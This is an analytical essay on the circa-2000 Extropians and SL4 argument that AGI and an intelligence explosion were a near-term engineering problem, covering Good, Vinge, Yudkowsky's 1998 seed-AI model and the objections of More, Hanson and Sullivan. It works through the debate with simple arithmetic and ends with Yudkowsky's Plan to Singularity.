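# The argument that AGI is a near-term engineering problem, and the objection that it skips the hard steps

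## The argument, the mailing lists and what counts as a skipped step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Around 2000, a small group of programmers and writers on the internet mailing lists Extropians and SL4 argued that building such a system was a near-term engineering problem. They thought that a modest team could, within about a decade, write a program able to improve its own code, and that the program would soon far surpass human intelligence. Critics, some of them on the same lists, replied that the argument skipped the hard steps, meaning those that depend on a discovery nobody has made or a quantity nobody has measured.

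The group called the program a seed AI. It would start below human ability, and its programmers would design it to understand and rewrite itself. They hoped this would set off recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement also makes the system better at improving itself. Ordinary learning does not do this, since practice makes a chess program better at chess but not at writing chess programs.

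A compiler, the program that translates human-written code into machine instructions, comes closer. An optimizing compiler makes the translated program run fast, so if a programmer feeds it its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. Compiling the same source again with the faster copy brings no further improvement, because both copies apply the same optimizations. Jason Resch discussed this case in *everything-list and the Singularity*, a thread that Dai (2010) started on a philosophy mailing list. Resch wrote that the process lacks new knowledge of how to build the next compiler. A seed AI would have to find that knowledge itself in every round.

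If the rounds came faster and faster until the system far exceeded human ability, the result would be an intelligence explosion. An explosion that takes days to months, instead of years or decades, is a hard takeoff. "Singularity" is a looser term that refers to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow.

### Good and Vinge

The British statistician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965, in a passage that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention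 people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended, but nobody did.

Good's deduction is short because it starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, which by definition includes designing machines. In this passage, Good doesn't explain how to build that first machine or specify how much better its successor would be. A successor one per cent better and one ten times better would both fit the description.

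Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took up the idea in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, intimate interfaces between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he based his dates on the steady growth of computing power. The writer Charles Platt had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range of dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

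He was less confident about the software. He thought writing it would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and inferred that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not estimate the delay. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because in people the hardest development problems are already solved. Neither opinion supports a small team's hope of writing the program in ten years.

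Even the hardware target was in dispute. Vinge reported that at an August 1992 workshop, one minority put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while another suspected a gap of ten orders. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap takes about 20 years to close and the larger about 66. If the larger gap were real, Vinge expected the effort to fail, with hardware performance starting to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed for further progress. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after success.

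### From Extropians to SL4

Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Their mailing list was the main place where people debated Vinge's idea in the 1990s. The record of its first years is poor. A member's message quoted in *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a list with no archive of its early days, open only to paying members, who could not copy posts to outsiders. Later posts survive, including a serious debate from September 1998. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves this exchange among eight people, including Vinge and the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote four of the fifteen posts and became one of the argument's most persistent critics.

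Some members wanted less debate and more work. *Singularity mailing list* records that in the same month one member set up a separate list on how to achieve superintelligence, and another pointed readers to a list on practical ways to prepare for the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who had published a model of a self-improving program in 1998, started the most deliberate of these offshoots. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted on 5 April 1999, announced a list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. His reasons were that the Extropians list had too little discussion of what to do now, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts.

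Yudkowsky approved every member himself. His charter offered places to people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and he judged them on pragmatism, readability, discretion and "dedication to the Singularity". He would adjust the last standard according to supply and demand, and he expected to admit any millionaire who thought he or she "might" be interested. He barred discussion of the Singularity itself, ethics, philosophy and any question that did not affect an immediate choice. Members could still use a special subject tag to object that a post contained a factual or logical error. Someone who published an article could reply to a response once, and after that the two had to continue on the Extropians list or write a new article of equal quality.

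*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian, for the wider community, as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to that end. An earlier usage had covered anyone who advocated the idea that a singularity would happen, but Yudkowsky required action. His other definitional principles were that the Singularity is a natural event that technology triggers, and that a Singularitarian wants it for everyone, so someone who seeks it only for themselves does not qualify. He wrote that the principles were "not articles of faith" and that he had no special authority over them. One stated purpose of the definitional principles was to make it easier to say "Singularitarians believe", but none of them specifies how the AI would work or when it would arrive.

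SL4 was running by March 2000. An early message, Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, replies to a 12 March post that had shared a newspaper report on the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear that new technologies could cause something like human extinction. The initials stand for "Shock Level 4", from a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rank people by the future technologies that no longer startle them. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, explained that the scale measures what a person can take in stride, not what they know. Someone at level 2 can contemplate galactic exploration calmly, and level 4 is the level of superhuman intelligence.

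In July 2000 Yudkowsky's circle founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the kind of organisation Yudkowsky (1999) had proposed in *The Plan to Singularity*. Its newsletter went out on SL4. The list also drew people from neighbouring groups, including Wei Dai, who ran the philosophy list where Resch later wrote. SL4's page about its chat room mentions considerable overlap with the Extropian and immortalist rooms. The term AGI was coming into use in these years, and in *PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* Yudkowsky (2002) announced a chapter for a book on "Artificial General Intelligence" edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. SL4's last day is not well documented, but by the spring of 2011 the list was so quiet that a subscriber proposed closing it formally. Much of the conversation had moved to the blog LessWrong, which was about a thousand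 times as active.

### Admission and dissent

SL4 had looser rules than the Singularitarians list, but it was not an open forum. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, and said it usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". According to the chat room's page, the chat was sometimes friendly to newcomers, unlike the mailing list.

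That much is on record, but how the rules affected the quality of the argument is a matter of inference. The inference is reasonable, because members of a list devoted to advanced topics could easily treat the question of whether anyone knows how to build a seed AI as one of the basics. People who doubted that anyone did had less reason to join and, on the Singularitarians list, less chance of being admitted. The lack of discussion is therefore little evidence that the premise was sound, since the list would have been quiet about it either way.

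The shock levels may have added to the effect. *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, told readers they had found their level when lower ones seemed boring and higher ones "flaky". A reader could easily conclude that anyone who finds superintelligence implausible has not yet reached level 4, though the notice warned against treating any level as the correct one. In *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later discussion of the scale, a participant compared getting used to such ideas to standing in front of a cliff every day for a month. The fear fades with practice, but the cliff is still as high.

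Some of the evidence counts against this inference. The Extropians list stayed open for the disputes that Yudkowsky sent there, and many people read both lists. Richard Loosemore's complex-systems objection appeared on SL4 itself in 2005 and 2006. A real test of the inference would also need a count of which premises members attacked on each list, and no such count exists.

### The five-step argument

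Advocates have put the case for a near-term Singularity in many ways. Most versions come down to five steps:

1. People can build a capable AI programmer from principles they already know or nearly know.
2. That programmer can improve its own design.
3. Each improvement makes possible another at least as large.
4. Hardware, experiments and other outside inputs do not stop the loop.
5. The system therefore soon far exceeds people.

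The date depends mostly on step 1, which Good assumed and Vinge expected to be slow. Step 2 is easy to meet if a system only has to improve its own design, since a compiler that speeds itself up has, in a sense, done that. The argument requires something more difficult, a system that improves the part of itself that does the improving.

Step 3 needs the words "at least as large" because the total gain can be limited if each improvement is smaller than the last. If the first improvement is one unit and each improvement makes possible another k times its size, the total never passes 1/(1 − k) units when k is below 1. That limit is two units when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9, however many rounds the system runs. The limit disappears only when k reaches 1. Ten units might still be a lot if the first improvement was large, so a k just under 1 would not by itself ensure that humans remain superior.

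Step 4 concerns bottlenecks, which are inputs that limit progress no matter how much people add of everything else. In the 2010 thread, Resch imagined a program that designs computer chips and moves onto each new chip as soon as it exists, so it can design the next one faster. But someone still has to manufacture each chip. If design takes nine months and manufacturing takes three, an infinitely fast designer shortens the cycle from twelve months to three, and only faster manufacturing can shorten it further. Even without bottlenecks, step 5 could fail because progress takes too long to count as "soon", or because the abilities that grow are not the ones in which AI needs to surpass people.

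### Three ways to skip a step

An author can name a mechanism without specifying it, as in "The AI rewrites its code to become more intelligent." A specification would cover what changes the program tries, how it tells a better version from a worse one, and what resources each test needs, in enough detail for a programmer to start work. Skeletori, a pseudonymous critic in the 2010 thread, argued that self-improvement is a search for better rules of search, and that such searches repeatedly get stuck on plateaus and break free only for a while. He said that genetic algorithms that evolve their own rules do not produce runaway improvement in practice, and he thought believers were counting on a "magic process" to appear at some higher level of intelligence. His examples show only that the methods people had tried did not produce runaway improvement. After Resch replied that human minds running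 on computers could think a million times faster, Skeletori conceded that a large acceleration of events was possible. He added that he would have to define how to measure intelligence before he could talk about its exponential growth.

The lack of a unit leads to a different fault, the assumed growth rate. In a March 2000 letter to a programmers' magazine, reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), Yudkowsky asked what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The next doublings would take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the infinite series would add up to four years. He called the speculation half-serious, but it shows how much can depend on one unstated number. The series holds only if every doubling needs the same amount of research as the one before. If each instead needs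 r times as much, a number the letter doesn't estimate, the nth doubling takes 2 × (r/2)ⁿ⁻¹ years. With r at 1.5, the series adds up to eight years. With r at 2, every doubling takes two years, as it did before the AIs took over. With r at 3, progress slows, and the doublings take two years, three, four and a half, and so on.

A conclusion can also lie far outside the range of its evidence. The same letter includes an example that Yudkowsky offered as a confusion to avoid. The history of world population fits a hyperbola much better than an exponential curve, but that hyperbola goes to infinity in 2029, which nobody expects population to do. The curve fit the centuries that supplied the data but was useless for predicting what came after, and population growth had been slowing since the 1960s. Vinge's comparison of the coming change with the rise of humankind has a similar weakness. It uses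 one past transition, between kinds of animal that nobody designed, to forecast a transition between machines that somebody would design. The analogy may be apt, but it gives no basis for estimating how fast the change would happen.

An argument with any of these faults may still have a true conclusion. People have often named a mechanism years before they could specify it.

### Multiplying the steps

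An argument can be unlikely to hold as a whole even if each of its five steps is likely. If someone gives each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is about 59 per cent.

The condition "given that the earlier ones are" matters because, if the principles of AGI turned out to be simple enough for a small team to find, self-improvement would probably be easier too. Multiplying five unconditional guesses would therefore give too low an estimate. A hostile critic can also make the product as small as they like by splitting the argument into more steps. For example, ten steps at 80 per cent each give only 11 per cent.

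The 33 per cent is the chance that greater-than-human intelligence arrives by this one chain, and reading it as the chance of arrival by any route is the larger mistake. Vinge described four routes, and the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) listed brain–computer interfaces, biological augmentation, genetic engineering and the computer emulation of scanned brains alongside AI. If those other routes together have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding when the chain fails, the total rises to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or about 53 per cent. The routes' chances are not independent either, because most of them need better hardware and so share some risks. The other routes also support only the broad conclusion that greater-than-human intelligence will arrive. Success in genetic engineering, for example, would not support the claim that a small team can write a seed AI within ten years.

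## Yudkowsky's 1998 model of a self-improving program

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity from scientists, science fiction writers and transhumanists. Yudkowsky contributed a comment, then replied to several of the others at greater length. In *Singularity Analysis*, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", Yudkowsky (1998) tried to work out how a program that rewrites itself would develop, and whether an AI that reached human level would soon surpass it.

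The essay draws on a longer document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which describes the design of a particular seed AI. Yudkowsky announced that document on the Extropians list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, and credited the philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, with prompting it. More had doubted that human-level AI would lead immediately to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky began listing the properties of a seed AI relevant to this question, and ended up with about 200 kilobytes of text.

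### Power, efficiency and intelligence

The model has three quantities. Power is the raw computing speed available to the program. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. In a post to the list, where he used "optimization" for much the same thing, Yudkowsky wrote that one program is more optimized than another if it finds the same solution in the same time with half the processing power or memory. He conceded that the third quantity, intelligence, has no good definition, and suggested measuring parts of it, such as the ability to complete particular programming tasks.

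In Yudkowsky's 1998 model, power and efficiency together determine a program's intelligence, and a more intelligent program is better at optimizing its own code. Yudkowsky assumed that power would stay roughly fixed in the short term. Even then, the program can make its code more efficient, become more intelligent on the same hardware, and find improvements it missed before.

The result depends on how large a further gain each gain produces. Suppose each extra point of intelligence adds *a* units of efficiency, and each unit of efficiency adds *b* points of intelligence. A one-point gain in intelligence then produces a further gain of *ab* points after one trip round the loop, so k, the multiple discussed under step 3, equals *ab*.

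Yudkowsky didn't write this formula. He discussed *a*, the slope of efficiency plotted against intelligence, and said the AI has "bottlenecked" when this slope flattens out. But the program gets stuck whenever k is below 1, even if the slope is far from zero. Improvements to a program come in whole steps, so the shrinking gains eventually stop.

Yudkowsky defined the Transcend Point as the point where each gain in intelligence brings enough extra efficiency to produce an equal or greater gain, meaning that k in the formula has reached 1. He also allowed a looser condition, any gain that "sustains the reaction". Beyond the Transcend Point he expected a Singularity Point, where the AI can also increase its power, for example by improving circuit design or helping to develop nanotechnology. He listed several opinions on how far the process would then go: it might continue forever, reach infinity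 in a finite time, or die out at a level unimaginably far above people.

An example shows how sensitive the model is. A program starts at 100 points of intelligence and gains 10 in the first round, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before.

| Multiple | Second gain | Total gain after 20 rounds | Total gain if the rounds never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 88 | 100 |
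| 1 | 10 | 200 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 11 | 573 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 12 | 1,867 | no limit |

With a multiple of 0.5, the program ends at 120, slightly better than it began. With a multiple of 1.2, it reaches 1,967 after 20 rounds and its gains are still growing. Over the first two rounds, the program gains 10 and then 5 in the first case, and 10 and then 12 in the second. The dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is over this multiple, which he had not measured. The model also doesn't specify how long a round takes, so 20 rounds might take 20 hours or 20 years.

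He later softened the distinction between getting stuck and breaking through. In the same post to the list, he wrote that with power held constant, the gains presumably add up to a finite amount, which is a bottleneck if small and a breakthrough if large. So k doesn't need to reach 1 for a breakthrough. With k at 0.99, the program in the example would eventually gain 1,000 points, though the first 500 would take 69 rounds. He wrote that what mattered was whether the AI ended up intelligent enough to build technologies such as nanotechnology, or to clearly beat people in every field.

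### The bottleneck at architecture

Yudkowsky expected the program to get stuck when it had to understand its own architecture, meaning how its parts fit together and what each one contributes. Without that understanding, a program can speed up its existing parts, including the part that does the speeding up. The optimizing compiler does this, and it soon runs out of things to improve. A program that understands its architecture could write new abilities for itself or design a better AI from scratch. He therefore thought architecture was probably both the main obstacle and the Transcend Point, and that an AI that got past it would "go all the way".

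Yudkowsky's precedent was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to work in new fields. He thought this showed where a self-improving program would stop improving, but wrote that it was "just a guess" that there would be no later stopping point.

The sharp jump afterwards depends on what he called the AI Advantage, the combination of human-style thought with a computer's speed at simple repetitive work. He imagined merging the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. The merged player could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and examine a million moves within a fraction of a second. Similarly, an AI programmer could have something like a visual cortex for code, and would perceive a program's structure as directly as people perceive an object's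 shape. It would debug and rewrite itself much better than its makers could, so an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level.

Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would be stuck below human level for a long time, then suddenly rise and quickly pass it. The rise would end only when the AI was intelligent enough to create faster hardware by new means.

Much would depend on the computer. In one of his cases, programmers are so much clumsier than nature that a crude, barely conscious AI needs a hundred times the power of a human brain. If it later becomes as efficient as the brain, its old mind takes up only 1 per cent of the machine, leaving 99 per cent for further growth, so the jump is bigger when the programmers start out worse. In the opposite case, the programmers are better than nature, and the AI reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power.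 It then has no spare capacity and might stay at human level for years while hardware doubled two or three more times. He thought ten years was the upper limit for such a delay but didn't show how he arrived at that figure.

He acknowledged that changing the amount of power might put a bottleneck almost anywhere, and that nobody knew how. The model allows both an immediate jump and a ten-year wait at human level, so nobody can use it to predict which would happen until someone supplies the numbers.

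### More's objection

Max More accepted that AI could reach human level but questioned the next stage, in which it makes itself smarter. He agreed that faster hardware would let such an AI think faster, but argued that a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to raise themselves to a higher level. He saw no reason why AIs should do better, since a community of people can make up for its slowness by dividing up the work. A fast AI would also have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower minds. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought big improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

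Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. His first answer, the AI Advantage, was that an AI with all human abilities would be a far better programmer than any cognitive scientist and, unlike them, could rewrite itself. This is a fair reply to the comparison with cognitive scientists, but it doesn't establish how much an AI would gain from rewriting itself.

He then offered a stronger argument for More's position than More had. The argument was that people all have roughly the same level of intelligence, and perhaps that level marks a universal bottleneck. He wrote that anyone guessing where AIs will stop improving "could do worse" than to guess that level.

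He replied that a process directed by genes, and much simpler than human intelligence, wires the human brain. If anything has got stuck, it is that process. Clever people did not become clever by redesigning their own brains, so the human plateau doesn't show where a self-designing mind would stop. He added that brains stopped growing because extra neurons needed more food than they were worth to our ancestors, which would mean that diet caused the plateau rather than a limit on intelligence.

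The first part of the reply is good because evolution's failure to go further doesn't prove that an engineer would fail. But while it removes one reason to expect a halt near human level, it gives no reason to expect a jump. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this, since he says twice in the essay that More could be right and once that More could be wrong.

More's points about money, experiments and cooperation concern step 4 of the argument, the outside inputs. For these, Yudkowsky relied on nanotechnology, which would let a superintelligence make its own hardware quickly. He didn't claim to know the field, and said in the September 1998 exchange among Finney and colleagues that he took the existence of such fast technologies on the word of Eric Drexler, the main advocate of nanotechnology. Even if Drexler was right about the physics, the AI would have to get the first such device built with ordinary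 tools, at the speed those tools allow.

### Hanson's economic doubts

Hanson looked for the assumption that produced the explosion. He described an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter, working faster as it gets smarter. If the job never gets harder, each improvement takes about 1 per cent less time than the last, and all the times add up to 101 times the first. An engineer that needed a month for the first improvement would reach infinite intelligence in about eight and a half years. If each job is instead 2 per cent harder than the last, each improvement takes about 1 per cent longer than the one before, and there is no explosion.

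Yudkowsky had reasons to think that the jobs do get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so further schooling eventually brings less benefit. Scores on intelligence tests had risen through the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers more productive for decades, but chips hadn't improved any faster because the design problems had also become harder.

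Yudkowsky also posted his reply to More on the Extropians list, as *Human AI to superhuman*, and Hanson answered on 8 September. Hanson drew three lessons from the history of human self-improvement: easy improvements come first, whole economies improve together rather than individuals improving alone, and most growth comes from many small improvements. He asked why an isolated seed AI would find a long run of large, easy improvements.

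Yudkowsky replied that nothing in nature improves itself the way a seed AI would. Evolution improved people, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. That December, Yudkowsky applied the same point to Hanson's examples. Whatever raised test scores had improved brains but not evolution, which designs them, and better chips had not improved the brains of chip designers. A program that becomes more intelligent can find improvements it couldn't find before, so each gain in intelligence gives it a new set of easy improvements to make.

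This is Yudkowsky's best answer to Hanson, because it explains how the supply of easy improvements might last. But whether k is above or below 1 now depends on the unknown length of the new list, which might be longer than the old one or much shorter. Damien Sullivan, another member of the mailing list, added that the loop was already partly closed, because engineers used existing chips to lay out and simulate new ones. This gave steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason why the next stage should be explosive.

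The two men also disagreed about prehistory. Yudkowsky cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as a sudden leap after ages of stability. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that such events raised the rate of growth rather than the level. The number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold within a few years. On that pattern, a self-improving AI might start an era of faster growth, well short of what he called "AI gods in a few weeks".

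On 17 September Hanson asked which comparisons Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, suggesting world economic growth, animal learning and the record of AI research, among others. He also asked what evidence could support the theory if none of these counted. Yudkowsky accepted none of them because he had a design to reason from. He said his theory had "advanced enough to disprove, but not to prove", and that he could use it to find flaws in other people's forecasts. This claim is modest and reasonable, but a forecast of a hard takeoff needs positive support, and finding errors in slower forecasts doesn't provide it.

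Hanson repeatedly asked Yudkowsky to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining", and proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn. On 24 September he turned the model into equations and asked whether they were what Yudkowsky meant. In them, three unspecified functions gave the speed at which an AI could raise its power, optimization or intelligence if it worked on that one alone. Hanson complained that he had expected an argument that a breakthrough was plausible, but Yudkowsky had listed a breakthrough as one possibility among several.

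Yudkowsky answered, in a passage Hanson quoted in his next post, that if the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached, so that y′ = f(y), then for any reasonable function f the curve is either flat or sharp. But f(y) = 1/y is a counterexample. Improvement gets harder in proportion to the level, and y grows roughly as the square root of time, so it keeps rising without taking off, and doubling the level takes about four times as long. With f(y) = y, growth is an ordinary exponential, and with f(y) = y² it reaches infinity in a finite time. The equation permits all of these curves, so choosing between them requires knowing f.

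Yudkowsky also suggested that technology might grow at a rate of eᵗ, where t is the level of technology. Hanson pointed out that this leaves out the constants, and that with the wrong ones substantial growth could take centuries. If the rate is *a*·eᵇᵗ and t starts at zero, technology becomes infinite after 1/(*ab*) years. With *b* equal to 1, that is two years when *a* is 0.5 and 200 years when *a* is 0.005. Yudkowsky agreed that his equation was "just as worthless" as the argument from Moore's law, which extrapolates from the steady doubling of computing speed. He used that argument again in his letter of March 2000. He said both were simple analogies that lacked the detail needed for a realistic discussion.

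The most productive exchange came three days later, when Hanson, as quoted by Yudkowsky, imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which would either fail or make it 10 per cent better. A better AI tests each idea faster, but a sensible one will already have tried the most promising ideas, so the remaining ones are less promising. Yudkowsky welcomed this as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear, and Hanson replied that he had already made it in his first comment on Vinge.

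In the worked example, suppose the multiple, k, starts at 1.2 but falls by 0.05 every round as the easy ideas run out. The gain per round grows from 10 points to almost 16, then shrinks. After 20 rounds the gains total about 151 points, compared with 1,867 when k stays at 1.2, and later rounds would add almost nothing. Someone who measured the multiple in the first round would have found it above 1 and might have predicted an explosion.

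Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was picturing a single AI improving over months or years, while he was picturing a series of AIs built by human programmers. Each AI would either reach its full potential within hours or get so stuck that it would need centuries. This would explain why nobody had seen a slow takeoff in a program. It also means that, until one breaks through, progress is only as fast as the programmers' work.

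### Sullivan's argument from complexity

In Hanson's collection, Sullivan mainly discussed what people could understand after a Singularity. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan thought the human mind was general in this sense, so a broad-minded person with enough time and data could follow anything a superintelligence thought. He allowed that a human memory might be too small to hold all the parts of some ideas, but he considered this no more profound than the difference between a computer with a lot of memory and one with little.

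Yudkowsky called the claim "flat wrong" mathematically. He imagined a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states could reproduce. A person could work through it step by step with pencil and paper, but the brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses and could never hold all of it. His arithmetic is sound, because an incompressible description of such a machine would need at least one bit per state, so every synapse would have to store ten thousand bits. He also thought that a superintelligence could write quite short programs that people could read but not understand, much as someone simulating another person's neurons by hand would never see that person's thoughts.

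Sullivan had already conceded most of this when he mentioned memory. The remaining question was whether following a process one piece at a time counts as understanding it, and Yudkowsky thought that fighting over this was silly. The answer doesn't affect the multiple, because a superintelligence could arrive within a day or take two centuries whether or not people could understand it.

### Eurisko, Deep Blue and the brain as evidence

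Lenat wrote Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that tell a program where to search for good ideas. Its best-known success came in 1981, when a fleet that Lenat designed with its help won a national tournament of the wargame *Traveller*. In Yudkowsky's summary of its central idea, heuristics that apply to any field can also apply to the field of heuristics, and so improve themselves. Eurisko gives some support to step 2, even in its demanding form, because it worked on the part of itself that did the improving. Yudkowsky was impressed enough to write in 1998 that he would have put the chance of a Singularity at 5 per cent when Lenat ran it.

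But this didn't happen, so Eurisko is evidence against step 3, at least for programs of its design. Yudkowsky inferred that Eurisko was held back by its inability to program new fields. He may be right, but one program that stopped can't show what would have happened if somebody had given it that ability.

According to Hanson, Lenat drew a different lesson, that researchers had already found most of the big insights and that further progress depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat went on to do this in Cyc, a long-running project to build a store of common sense. Yudkowsky replied "Lenat's wrong" and said that Cyc had failed all its major goals. If Cyc did fail, that counts against Lenat's remedy, but it doesn't show that any big insights were left to find.

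Hanson proposed a way to test whether a handful of big insights explained most progress in AI. If they did, they would fit on a page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky produced one-sentence versions for Eurisko and four other examples, and compared them with general relativity, which can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand. The comparison partly supports Hanson's point, since those years are spent learning many smaller ideas. Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, doubted that the examples were big wins. Neural networks dated from the 1940s, and in 1998 he still found it hard to prove that they had brought AI any closer. He wrote that if the Singularity depended on advances like these, the average person would take a century or so to notice it. His verdict on neural networks looks much too harsh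 today, but the half-century they needed supports his point that such advances take effect slowly.

Deep Blue and an earlier chess computer, Deep Thought, showed that with enough computation, a simple search can produce play of a different quality. This supports a small part of step 5, the claim that machines can far exceed people in a field that suits them. It doesn't support steps 2 and 3, because engineers made every improvement to these machines. It also makes step 4 look harder, since a program whose ability comes from raw computing power will need more of that power to improve. The merged Kasparov is a thought experiment, and half of the merger is a human-level mind, which step 1 has yet to provide.

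The human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, and that it can run on neurons that fire only a couple of hundred times a second. That makes step 1 possible in principle, though Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew how the brain wires itself or what architecture its genes specify. He also argued that extra neurons in the right place make a person noticeably smarter, which would suggest that intelligence can exceed the human level, as step 5 requires. He said he had personally witnessed this but would find it hard to prove. The brain is no evidence for steps 2 and 3 by his own reasoning, because he replied to More that brains do not redesign themselves.

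Step 1 therefore rested on *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky made this point on 11 September, writing that nobody could challenge or support the idea of a seed AI without a specific architecture to discuss. The day before, he had listed his projections for his own architecture. Its major gap was symbol formation, roughly the AI's ability to form its own concepts. Once somebody had filled that gap, the AI would get stuck at architecture, break through and go on to human intelligence, which would be easy to enhance. He put the sudden leap to far above human level below a line reading "Begin guesses". He added that since everyone else's assumptions were flawed, his own probably were too.

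On 18 September, Yudkowsky told the list he thought he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years, given a computer as powerful as the brain and a Manhattan Project to help him. With substantially less computing power it would probably take ten years, and the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

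## The Plan to Singularity, 2000

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and 2000, lists what to build to reach greater-than-human intelligence in five or ten years. He thought it was the first attempt to sketch a complete path to that goal. The path starts with a programming language that a few volunteers could start work on immediately, and ends with an AI that takes over the project from its makers.

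Yudkowsky worked backwards from the last thing to build, a seed AI he called Elisson, which *Coding a Transhuman AI* had already described. Early on 28 April 1999, he saw what looked like a route to it. His ideas for a new programming language could lead to a self-improving compiler, and the compiler could lead to the Singularity. He then arranged the stages so that each would create the conditions for the next.

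Working backwards from a goal shows what has to exist first, but not whether anyone can build it. A person who wants to visit another star can work back to a very fast ship, its engine and the fuel, and that list may be correct even if nobody knows how to make the engine.

### Why 2010

Yudkowsky set the target at 2010 and would have preferred 2005. But he guessed that at the current rate of progress, AI would not arrive until 2020, while molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would arrive in about 2010. He feared that armies would use nanotechnology in a war that might kill everyone, so he thought AI had to come first.

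He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with a midpoint of 2012 that he had since moved to 2010 or earlier. For AI he gave a single year, which he called a best guess, and did not explain where it came from.

Yudkowsky therefore had to bring AI forward by ten years, or fifteen to meet the date he preferred. He thought this was plausible because AI is easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. That may be true of the programming, since more programmers can write more code. More people would also have a better chance of making a missing discovery, but nobody knows how many it would take to bring it ten years closer. The danger from nanotechnology was a reason to hurry, but it didn't show that hurrying would work. He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005, or on having until 2020 to finish.

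### Flare and the first Aicores

In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted an industry that would grow as fast as the Web had. Volunteers would write the core software as open source, which anyone could read, use and improve, and companies would build products on it. The selling point would be cheaper software. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time, and thought an AI with a kind of visual cortex for code, which he had imagined in 1998, would be an enormous help. Programmers now use AI to write and debug code, though it was developed in a very different way.

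The technical timeline has fourteen stages and begins with Flare, the new programming language. Flare would store programs, their data and ideally their running state in XML, a format that arranges information as a tree of labelled items. Anyone can add a label to an item without disturbing the rest, so a programmer or another program could attach a note explaining what a piece of code is for, and an AI could read it later. The first version, Flare Zero, would offer most of the useful features. Flare One would complete the language and let programs examine their own code, and Flare Two would build AI into the language.

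"The Plan to Singularity" proposed developing AI from Aicore, a general framework for intelligent programs. Its building blocks were domain modules, or "domdules", each covering one field. A domdule would let the AI represent, notice, understand and invent things in its field. In a module for a company's cash flow, representing means storing payments and balances, and noticing means spotting simple facts, such as a payment that recurs every month. Understanding means connecting those facts to causes and purposes. Inventing means starting with a goal, such as never being overdrawn, and designing a payment schedule that meets it.

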